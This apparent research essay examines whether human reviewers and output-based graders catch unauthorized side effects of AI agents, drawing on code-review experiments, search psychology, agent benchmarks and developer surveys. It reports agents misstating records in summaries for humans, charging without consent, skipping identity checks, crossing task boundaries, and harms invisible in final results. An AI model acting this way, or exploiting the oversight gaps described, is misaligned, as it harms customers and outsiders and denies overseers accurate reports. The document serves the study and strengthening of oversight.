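The best evidence on whether reviewers of finished work notice harm that nobody asked them to look for predates today's coding agents. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code for registering users of a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws. After a database error, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

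Each reviewer received one of four sets of instructions at random. One group was asked to do an ordinary review. A second group was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same security instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had 7 items that all applied to this code.

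| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper describes an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but that figure is an odds ratio. With the two flaws pooled, the instruction alone raised detection from 12 percent to 54 percent, a little more than fourfold, which is still a very large effect for a short instruction. The checklists made no significant difference, even the one with only relevant items.

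These results suggest that many of the ordinary reviewers could have found the flaws but were looking for something else. When asked why they had missed the logged password, nine said they had concentrated on matters other than security, six said they had overlooked the line, and four said they lacked the knowledge. The only reviewer who found it worked at a bank that sends staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Those who missed the MD5 flaw most often said they lacked the knowledge, and three said finding such flaws was not their responsibility.

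Telling reviewers what else to look for takes an employer very little effort, but the experiment probably overstates how much a standing instruction would achieve. Reviewers who hear about security just before a single review may reasonably suspect that the code contains a flaw. An engineer who has worked under the same instruction for a year and found nothing in the last two hundred changes has less reason to suspect one. The participants were also volunteers, reviewing unfamiliar code in return for a \$5 donation to charity, and most people who opened the experiment didn't finish it.

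Both flaws were in the code on the reviewer's screen, so every reviewer had a chance to see them. Reviewers who see only the deliverable have no chance to see a side effect outside it. A logged password is also a defect in the product, so a paying customer has some reason to want it found. For both reasons, the ordinary reviewers' rates of 3 and 21 percent are more likely to overstate than understate how often deliverable review catches side effects.

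The economic theory left open whether checking for correctness helps or hinders the search for other harm. In an earlier experiment from the same research group, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, planted an ordinary bug and a security flaw in code for managing employees' vacations. People who found the bug should have found the flaw more often if careful bug-hunting also turns up security flaws, and less often if it uses up their attention.

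Neither pattern appeared clearly. Of the 146 reviewers, 76 found the bug, and finding it had no statistically significant relationship with finding the security flaw. But the experiment was too small to rule out either a useful spillover or a substantial loss of attention. The published regression coefficient implies that finding the bug multiplied the odds of finding the flaw by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.5 to 4.2.

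Reviewers' success depended much more on how recognizable the flaw was. Eighty reviewers got code open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field, and 65 percent of them found it. The other 66 got code that failed to check whether a number was negative, which let users benefit in ways the company did not intend. Only 14 of them, or 21 percent, found it. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Eight of those who still missed it mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

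Much overreach, like the login in the invoice example, resembles the unchecked number more than it resembles SQL injection. A warning to watch for harm would do little to help a reviewer who doesn't know what the agent was allowed to do.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a small scale in code written with AI assistants. In 14 coding sessions, only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns. The remaining twelve either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities.

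### Missing the defects they were looking for

Reviewers also miss ordinary defects in agents' work, even when their only assignment is to make sure the work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks the researchers provided. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

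Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Lack of effort does not fully explain this, because in 65 of the 71 cases participants did some checking beyond what the task required. However, they often ran the wrong checks. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

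The researchers traced how far each attempt got, and their counts fit the earlier three-step formula surprisingly well. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 of the 71 cases, recognized what it meant in 30 of those, and then fixed the code in 26:

$$\frac{35}{71} \times \frac{30}{35} \times \frac{26}{30} = 0.49 \times 0.86 \times 0.87 \approx 0.37$$

(They fixed two more defects in other ways, which brings the total to 39 percent.) Most of the loss came at the first step. Once people saw revealing evidence, they usually understood it. To notice a side effect, a reviewer would first have to decide to open the agent's log or inspect a database, and a task about totaling charges gives no reason to do either.

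Expectations also made a difference. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and in the next three they fixed 51 percent of the silent defects, up from 28 percent. Some of that gain may come from practice. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. Only six people contributed to that last figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, a single success is enough to make people relax, and commercial users see many successes in a row.

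Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents apparently did not help.

### Rare targets

For two decades, psychologists have studied how well people check for things they rarely find, mostly by asking them to search images. In a 2005 experiment summarized in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target was present. People missed it 7 percent of the time when it appeared in half of the searches, and 30 percent of the time when it appeared in 1 percent of them. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and road scenes.

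The effect also occurs outside laboratories. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half contained cancer. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

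People miss a target even more often when it is extremely rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players spotted only 27 percent of those. Harm to outsiders in the worked example is similarly rare, occurring in 0.1 percent of tasks.

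Rarity doesn't always make things easier to miss. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Reviewers may therefore notice a harm that is obvious enough, even if it rarely occurs.

These findings apply best to action approval. An approver makes dozens of quick decisions about similar-looking prompts, nearly all of them harmless, which is close to what a baggage screener does. Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command to find in a session, and Yan's participants had seven in eighteen, so rarity could account for some of the gap between their results. It could also contribute to the decline within sessions. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and traced most missed rare targets to wandering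 attention. The same seems plausible for someone on their sixtieth permission prompt, but Anthropic did not measure attention, so this remains a guess.

Reviewing deliverables is less similar to screening. A code reviewer may spend an hour on one change and has to work out what it means, while a screener looks at an image for a few seconds. More importantly, a radiologist reading mammograms knows what cancer looks like and is trying to find it. The 30 percent miss rate comes from people searching for a rare thing they know about, so reviewers who aren't searching for side effects at all would presumably miss more.

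*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a larger reward, but that a target's frequency affected performance more than its reward. This fits the earlier argument that bonuses for catching rare errors become expensive, and suggests that even a generous bonus might not restore full attention.

A firm could also plant fake dangerous commands among the real ones and tell reviewers afterwards whether they had caught them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this approach on simple letter searches, and people missed fewer targets. But the benefit depended on how often each target appeared in the tests, so it may not extend far beyond the harms a firm thinks to fake. For example, reviewers who regularly catch fake deletions could still overlook a real misuse of a password.

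### What experts overlook while looking for something else

People can also miss something obvious while their attention is on another task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such research, describes a 2013 study by Drew and colleagues as perhaps the best known in radiology. The researchers asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer, in sets of chest scans. In the last set, they inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed most of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

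A commercial reviewer is in a similar situation, paid to look for one thing while another is in plain view. But a gorilla has no medical importance, so a radiologist who ignores it misses nothing that matters to the patient. Other experiments in the review used findings that did matter, such as a large breast mass that was visible while participants were searching the scan for something else.

Expertise may make this kind of blindness worse. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in one of the prints of a fingerprint-matching task and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They attribute this to experts having learned to ignore whatever does not help with the match. Similarly, a firm that hires better code reviewers could get more correct code but fewer reports of odd behavior elsewhere. This is speculative,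 though, and engineers may be more likely to notice a stray database query because it means much more to them than a gorilla does to a fingerprint analyst.

Radiology also provides the best counterexample. Hospitals expect radiologists to report incidental findings, meaning important problems other than the one that prompted the scan, such as a lung nodule on an image taken to check for pneumonia. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* stresses that radiologists rarely find these by chance. They are trained in what to look for, and some use search strategies designed for problems outside the main question. Failing to report a finding that turns out to matter is also a common cause of malpractice suits.

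So a profession can get specialists to notice more than they were asked about. But it took training, a recognized duty and the threat of lawsuits, and looking for other problems became part of the job. Few reviewers of AI agents' work now have any of these. The closest example in the code-review experiments is the bank employee who spotted the logged password and credited the bank's warning emails.

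### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have planted a side effect in an agent's work and asked reviewers only about the quality of the result. Dissanayake and colleagues come closest, but the defects in their study were all failures to do what the task required. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. That seems very likely for side effects, but nobody has measured how unreliable such review is or how much reviewers would find if they also had the agent's log.

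The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could hire working engineers through ordinary channels and pay them for correct decisions to accept or reject an agent's code changes. Each engineer would review perhaps ten changes to the same project over several days. Some changes would contain ordinary bugs, to make the task realistic and to check that the engineers were doing it. In one of the later changes, the code would be correct, but the agent would have done something nobody authorized, such as logging in with a password it had found.

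It matters that each reviewer meets only one side effect. A person who has found one will look for more, much as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after seeing their first results. The researchers would randomly vary what reviewers see and what they are told:

| Variation | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Code alone, code with the agent's summary, or code with the full log | How much detection depends on what the reviewer can see |
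| Instructions about correctness only, or about correctness and unauthorized actions | How much detection depends on what the reviewer is looking for |
| Harm to the customer, or to someone outside the company | Whether reviewers notice or report harm to outsiders less often |

The most informative group would be reviewers who have the full log but are told to check only whether the code is correct. They could detect a login that left no trace in the code, so the experiment would show whether people paid to ensure correct code notice it. Reviewers who see only the code cannot detect such a login, so their result is almost certain in advance.

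A low rate in that group could have several causes, and *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) offers a useful model for separating them. It asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either an examination finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television show *Doctor Who*. Researchers could put a line of nonsense near the unauthorized login in some logs. Reviewers who missed the nonsense probably never read that part, while those who reported it but not the login read the passage and failed to recognize the problem.

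Some reviewers might notice the login and say nothing, because reporting it earns them nothing and delays the job. The researchers would identify some of these cases by asking reviewers afterwards whether they saw anything else unusual. They would also need to count false alarms on changes where the agent did nothing wrong, since a reviewer who flags every log would catch every side effect but be useless to an employer.

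The number of reviewers needed depends on the size of the difference that the experiment should detect. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the detection rates in two groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants give a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 10 percent rate from a 20 percent rate takes about 196 people per group. Three levels of visibility and two sets of instructions make six groups, or roughly 1,200 reviewers, which is slightly more than Anthropic hired. Comparing harm to the customer with harm to outsiders within each group would double that number. Detecting an effect as large as the one in *Less is More* would take far fewer reviewers.

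Nearly all the experiments on deliverable review used short pieces of code, so it would also be valuable to test other office work. Researchers could ask editors to check an agent's market report for accuracy and give them a log showing that the agent got one figure by emailing a competitor's staff under a false name. Editors who verify sources would have a professional reason to ask where that figure came from, so they might catch more than programmers would.

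## Tests that compare an agent's result with how it got there

Even without the experiment just described, researchers can measure how much a perfect reviewer of results would miss. Several benchmarks now score each agent run twice, once on the final result and once on the procedure the agent followed. When a run passes on the result but fails on the procedure, a reviewer who sees only the result cannot catch the problem.

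Much of this work uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. The agent chats with a simulated passenger or shopper, must follow the company's written policy, and uses tools to look up and change records. The benchmark then compares the company's database with the one correct handling would have produced.

The database comparison is a more thorough inspection than most companies could buy, because it checks every record against a known correct answer. A real reviewer who looked at only one booking would miss wrong changes to other bookings, which the comparison catches.

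### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the right result but breaks a rule on the way. They scored each run on six yes-or-no checks. Four ask whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it did what it claimed to have done, and whether it reported data as its tools returned them. The other two ask whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered every direct question. A success counts only if the run passes all six:

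$$U' = U \times I_{pc} \times I_{pf} \times I_{ec} \times I_{df} \times I_{intent} \times I_{qf}$$

Here $U$ is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success and 0 otherwise. Each $I$ is 1 if the run passes the corresponding check and 0 if it fails, so one failed check makes the product zero.

The three models they tested all came out in the second half of 2025. The last column is calculated from the other two.

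| Model and task | Success on result | Success on result and all six checks | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |

A shop that chose between Kimi and Mistral by their results would have picked Mistral, which broke the rules far more often.

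GPT-5 scored the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it marked as corrupt successes and agreed with 94 to 95 percent of the verdicts. That check could not reveal violations that GPT-5 missed, so the true rates may be higher.

By definition, a corrupt success leaves the database in the expected state, so these figures exclude lasting damage such as a wrongly deleted booking. Many of the faults were in what the agent told people. GPT-5 had 32 corrupt successes on airline tasks. In 13 it broke the policy, for example by offering unauthorized compensation, and in 11 it misstated the policy. In 7 it failed to do something the passenger had confirmed.

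Some of these faults matter for safety oversight. In one GPT-5 run, a passenger falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still wrote "Gold member" in its summary for a human colleague. That colleague could have granted her benefits she wasn't owed. More importantly, anyone who relied on the agent's summary would have had false information about the case.

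Kimi overreached in a small way in two runs. When the airline's system rejected the certificate the passenger had chosen for a refund, the agent sent the money to a gift card without asking. Both runs passed because the answer key happened to specify the gift card.

Other corrupt successes passed only because the agent changed nothing, which earns full marks when the right response is to refuse a request. In one run, Mistral agreed to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel, but the simulated passenger ended the conversation before the agent could do so. The database was still correct, so the run passed. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) also criticizes database scoring for rewarding passivity and missing promises of forbidden actions. A real airline would probably learn of the broken promise when the passenger complained.

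### How serious the violations were

The six checks treat every violation as equally disqualifying, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher rate of hidden violations. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules and then check the record of each run against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had 58 runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them, or 83 percent.

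Most of what AgentPex found would not interest a safety reviewer. In 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's runs, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. AgentPex marked down one run in which the agent had correctly canceled two duplicate flights. The agent's faults included telling the passenger that her "itinerary now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments, and not looking up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. Many of the 48 runs probably contained no violation more serious than these.

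The same tool did find a serious problem in o4-mini, a model from April 2025. Seven times, the model went ahead with account changes without verifying the customer's identity. It was the only one of the three tested models to skip identity checks, yet it had by far the best score for following the required order of steps. A company that ranked the models on that score would have chosen o4-mini.

An agent that skips an identity check usually does no visible harm. If the caller is the account holder, the database ends up the same as it would have after a proper check. The damage comes when an impostor calls, and by then the agent may have skipped the check hundreds of times without a bad result for a reviewer to find.

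*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on rules that mostly have a legal basis. Its 120 tasks cover banking, healthcare, insurance and three other regulated fields. For example, some American banks require customers who report a payment error by phone to confirm it in writing. These banks must tell the customer so during the call and give the address. An agent can file the dispute correctly without mentioning the written confirmation, and the customer may then never send it.

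Seven models produced the right result in 582 of 840 runs, but 466 of those 582 (80 percent) failed on procedure. Newer models did somewhat better. GPT-5.4, from 2026, failed on procedure in 52 of its 77 runs with the right result, compared with 72 of 75 for GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. A language model made many of these judgments. When it marked a run as a failure, a human expert agreed 95 percent of the time. However, the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judging model's instructions, and the expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer.

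Even here, a run fails for any lapse, however minor, and the pass rate depends heavily on which rules count. In one variation, GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself instead of leaving that to the surrounding software, and only 0.8 percent of its runs passed on both result and procedure. When Yu and colleagues rescored the same runs without the rules on submitting forms, 18.3 percent passed.

Violation rates are much lower when the rules protect property. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership of an asset, under rules that specify which accounts the agent may use and which assets must not move. The percentages published in November imply that GPT-6.1 Sol broke such a rule in 5 of 211 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 6, and the weakest of the 15 models in 25. These tasks are too different from customer service for a close comparison,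 but the 80 percent figure should not be read as the share of successful runs in which an agent did something dangerous.

### Comparing the whole database

Reading the record of every run is slow, so it would be convenient if better checks of the results could replace it. The best evidence on how far they could is in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces Thinkingbox, a set of simulated businesses with 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. Each model attempted every task 20 times. After each attempt, Thinkingbox compared the entire final database with the intended one, so an agent could pass using any method that left the right records and no others.

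Like τ-bench, the test by Li and colleagues checks the whole database. But they also sorted the differences they found, which gives some idea of how common stray changes are. Across 12 models, 43 percent of the 79,853 failed runs contained at least one extra, unintended change. Not all of these changes were harmful, since a duplicate support ticket counts the same as a refund to the wrong person.

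Most failed runs also looked finished. In 81 percent of them, the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally. A reviewer who read only the agent's closing message would have had little reason to suspect a failure.

In one such run, a driver was seven days late with a \$210 insurance payment and asked for more time. Company policy allowed customers like her two payment arrangements in twelve months. The agent looked up her history, which showed two, and granted a third. Every tool call worked, and the agent told her the extension was in place. The database comparison caught the violation without anyone needing to read the log, because the number of arrangements had risen from two to three.

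Newer models still fail these tests often, so a database comparison can catch many errors. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5 percent of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3 percent.

A real company has no answer key, but it could get much of the same benefit from a list of everything the agent changed. The reviewer would check whether the task called for each change, much as a code reviewer does with a diff. For the insurance extension, the list would have contained a new due date, a higher count of arrangements and a support ticket. The reviewer could read it in a minute but would have to know the limit.

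The list can cover only systems the company can inspect. When Andrew's agent removed a stranger from a gym waiting list, the change was in the gym's database, which Andrew could not inspect.

### One run, three methods

In Cao and colleagues' airline tests, whether one Mistral run passes depends on the grading method. A simulated passenger asks to upgrade from basic economy to economy. Without looking up the current fare, the agent estimates it at \$200, subtracts \$131 for the old ticket, and quotes a difference of \$69. The passenger agrees to pay that amount from a gift card. The new fare is actually \$340, so the airline's system takes \$209 from the card. The agent reports this charge afterwards, and the passenger moves on to the baggage without objecting.

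Under Cao and colleagues' method, the run counts as a corrupt success. They record three failures: the agent gave false data, departed from what the passenger had agreed to, and charged the passenger without valid consent. Part of the evidence that the data was false is doubtful. They treat the \$131 as invented because the passenger had originally paid \$161, but \$340 minus \$209 is \$131, so the airline's system seems to have used the same figure. The charge was still \$140 more than the passenger had accepted.

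AgentPex would probably flag the run as well. One of the rules it extracted for the airline forbids giving information that came from neither the user nor the tools, and the \$200 estimate came from neither. But the flag might appear in a long list, next to flags for messages that combined text with a tool call. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that developers will stop paying attention if a tool reports small stylistic lapses alongside security problems.

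Thinkingbox's method would most likely pass this run. The seat, the passenger's name, the bags and the gift card balance all match the intended result, because \$209 was the correct price of the upgrade. Only 30 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks also grade the agent's final response. The misleading quote came much earlier, and the agent later stated the charge correctly.

An airline employee checking the booking would be in the same position as Thinkingbox. To find the problem, the employee would have to compare the price in the conversation with the charge on the card, and a correct booking would give them no reason to do that.

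### What the final records cannot show

Reading data doesn't change it, so in the invoice example, a full comparison of the customer database before and after would show no difference.

*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the boundary of an assignment when crossing it would help them reach the goal. Agents can get a secret value, called a flag, only by crossing the boundary. The benchmark's mechanical check of outcomes missed 331 of 558 violations, which an AI judge found by reading the full record. In 46 of the 331, the agent obtained the flag but did not submit it. In the other 285, the agent crossed the boundary but never got the flag, so even searching the whole record for the flag's value would have found nothing.

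Agents can also undo a change before anyone looks. NFT owners can give someone else permission to move their tokens, and that person can take the tokens until the owner revokes it. Wang and colleagues tested graders on 254 runs in which an agent granted such a permission and later revoked it. A grader that compared only the start and end states missed 239 of them, while one that replayed every step caught them all. Such misses seem to be rare in practice, though, as the first grader missed only 63 failures across all 3,195 runs in their main experiment.

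Better inspection of results can therefore reveal lasting changes in systems the reviewer can see, such as deleted records, duplicate refunds and permissions the agent left in place. Reviewers need the trace to see what data the agent read, what access it held temporarily, which checks it skipped and what consent it never obtained. Harms that reviewers can detect only from the trace also fall more often on somebody else, such as the people in the customer database or the passenger with the gift card.

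Checking traces need not be expensive. Sharma and colleagues estimate that AgentPex costs about two cents per run, far less than the \$60 audit in the earlier worked example, although a customer-service chat is much shorter than the log of a long programming job. A bigger worry is that the checker may not recognize the harm. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), an AI judge read full transcripts, including every tool call, and missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the benchmark's combination of fixed rules and AI judging caught. Giving the judge the system's audit logs as well did not help. The fixed rules matched the details of each tool call against a list of what was forbidden. A firm could do the same for harms it can name in advance, for instance by setting an alert for any time an agent logs in as an administrator. In the invoice example, that alert would have gone off before the agent read the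 first customer record.

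## What reviewers check in daily work

An alert for administrator logins works only if a firm records what its agents do, and only a fifth of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited agent actions. Their survey is the most direct evidence on whether people who check an agent's code also check its behavior, because the same people answered questions about both.

### A survey of 203 developers

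Wu and colleagues recruited current users of coding agents in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions. The largest cut removed 251 people recruited through social media or referrals who had finished in under 13 minutes, when pilot testers had typically needed 24. One answer removed in a later cut began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it.

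The screening probably improved the data, but it may also have biased the sample. People who rush through a questionnaire may also rush through permission prompts, so the remaining respondents could be more careful than the average developer. Nearly two thirds of them lived in the United States, and half used agents every day. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their results hold for all developers.

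All the answers are self-reports about the past month or a recent typical month. People forget routine clicks, and they tend to describe themselves as more diligent than they are. Admissions of casual approval are therefore probably more trustworthy than claims of careful review.

### Careful with code, casual with commands

Respondents rated how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Twenty-one percent often did so when the agent read passwords and other sensitive files, and 36 percent often did so when it used the internet, external services or connected tools. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one of the seven types.

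About half of the respondents carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of everyone else. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to show that the two habits are unrelated. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so the careful code reviewers' odds of often approving actions without close review could be less than half those of the other respondents, or somewhat higher.

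The 61 percent figure may be less worrying than it sounds. Someone who approves web searches without checking them but scrutinizes everything else counts as a casual approver. It is also reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless command quickly. Wu and colleagues did not ask about allowlists, which let chosen commands run without a prompt, so two respondents who gave the same answer may have seen very different prompts.

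The same survey provides some evidence of spillover. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about approving actions that involved secret files, destructive commands, personal or proprietary data, or changes to production settings. The rank correlations for these four types of action lie between −0.25 and −0.33. This means that a randomly chosen developer who inspected diffs would be more careful than one who didn't about 63 to 66 percent of the time, counting ties as half. These links are modest, and they come from a set of 76 comparisons between review habits and types of action. In another of those comparisons, developers who consulted documentation approved the reading of secret files more casually. That result is hard to explain, and it suggests treating all of these links as leads for further research.

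Developers also stop agents fairly often. The most common reason, which 65 percent gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 percent had intervened over a wrong or overcomplicated approach. A customer who cares only about the result would intervene for both reasons. Fewer developers had intervened over unrequested changes (51 percent) or risky commands (34 percent), and the survey doesn't show how many risky commands they failed to stop.

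Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions more casually, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

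Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also see more prompts, and the adjustment may not fully account for their heavier use. Still, general awareness seems to have much less effect than the instruction in *Less is More* to look for security issues in the code at hand.

### Why a 97 percent approval rate is hard to interpret

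Usage records avoid the self-flattery that can distort people's own accounts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. (The 93 percent mentioned earlier comes from another of the company's posts.) But they reject 39 percent of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve permission prompts by reflex.

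That may be right, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Let $h$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $d$ the share of dangerous prompts that the user refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses, perhaps because the command is slow or pointless. The overall refusal rate is

$$R = h \times d + (1-h) \times f$$

Three invented users all approve 97 percent of their prompts:

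| Dangerous prompts | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 3% | 97% |

The user in the second row stops every dangerous command and the user in the third row stops none, but if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, their approval rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Telling them apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous. This was known in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, so its result of 13.6 percent is much better evidence of carelessness than the 97 percent figure.

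The plan rejections are ambiguous for a similar reason. A user may reject a plan because it involves touching a live database or because they prefer another design. A plan covers the whole task and comes before any work starts, so a user who wants a different result has good reason to say so then. The high rejection rate shows that users read plans, but not that they read them for safety. Users also can't learn from a plan about a password that the agent has yet to find.

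There is some direct evidence that harmful actions get past approvers in real use. Anthropic had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something the user had not explicitly asked for that was about as serious as deleting rows from a production database, or worse. Either someone approved those actions or the user's settings allowed them. The rate in ordinary sessions is presumably far lower, because the flagged sessions were selected for looking suspicious.

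Many actions run without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules permit almost anything, for example by allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The 97 percent describes only the prompts that remain, so it leaves out the decision to stop being asked, which is the largest decision many users make about oversight.

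### What changes with experience

Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions with its agents. New users automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

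Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, falling attention to prompts is partly a shift to another kind of checking, a possibility Wu and colleagues also raise about their own respondents. But the figures compare different people. People who reach 750 sessions presumably like the tool, and may have trusted it more from the start.

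Interrupting an agent is also a weak substitute for approving its actions when harm happens quickly. Half of Claude Code's work steps last less than about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone reads it. The longest steps ran for more than 45 minutes in early 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

The reasons people gave for interrupting were mostly about completing the task. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller groups interrupted because they already had what they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have stopped an agent from overreaching, but none of the listed reasons is about an unauthorized action.

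Oversight was also less common on harder work. When developers used Anthropic's models through its public interface, 87 percent of tool calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67 percent on complex tasks, such as searching for unknown security flaws. In the survey, too, people who delegated more looked less closely at each request. This pattern is a concern for safety oversight because an agent has more opportunities to overreach on a long, open-ended task.

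### How many agent-written changes a person reviews

Public projects on GitHub record who commented on each change and who approved it. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened by August 2025. For the 33,596 in projects with more than 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity), the dataset also includes reviews and comments. Many of the studies below use this subset, so they describe agents that are now more than a year old.

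Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on 61 percent of the 33,596 pull requests they studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Only AI reviewers had commented on another 23 percent, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16 percent.

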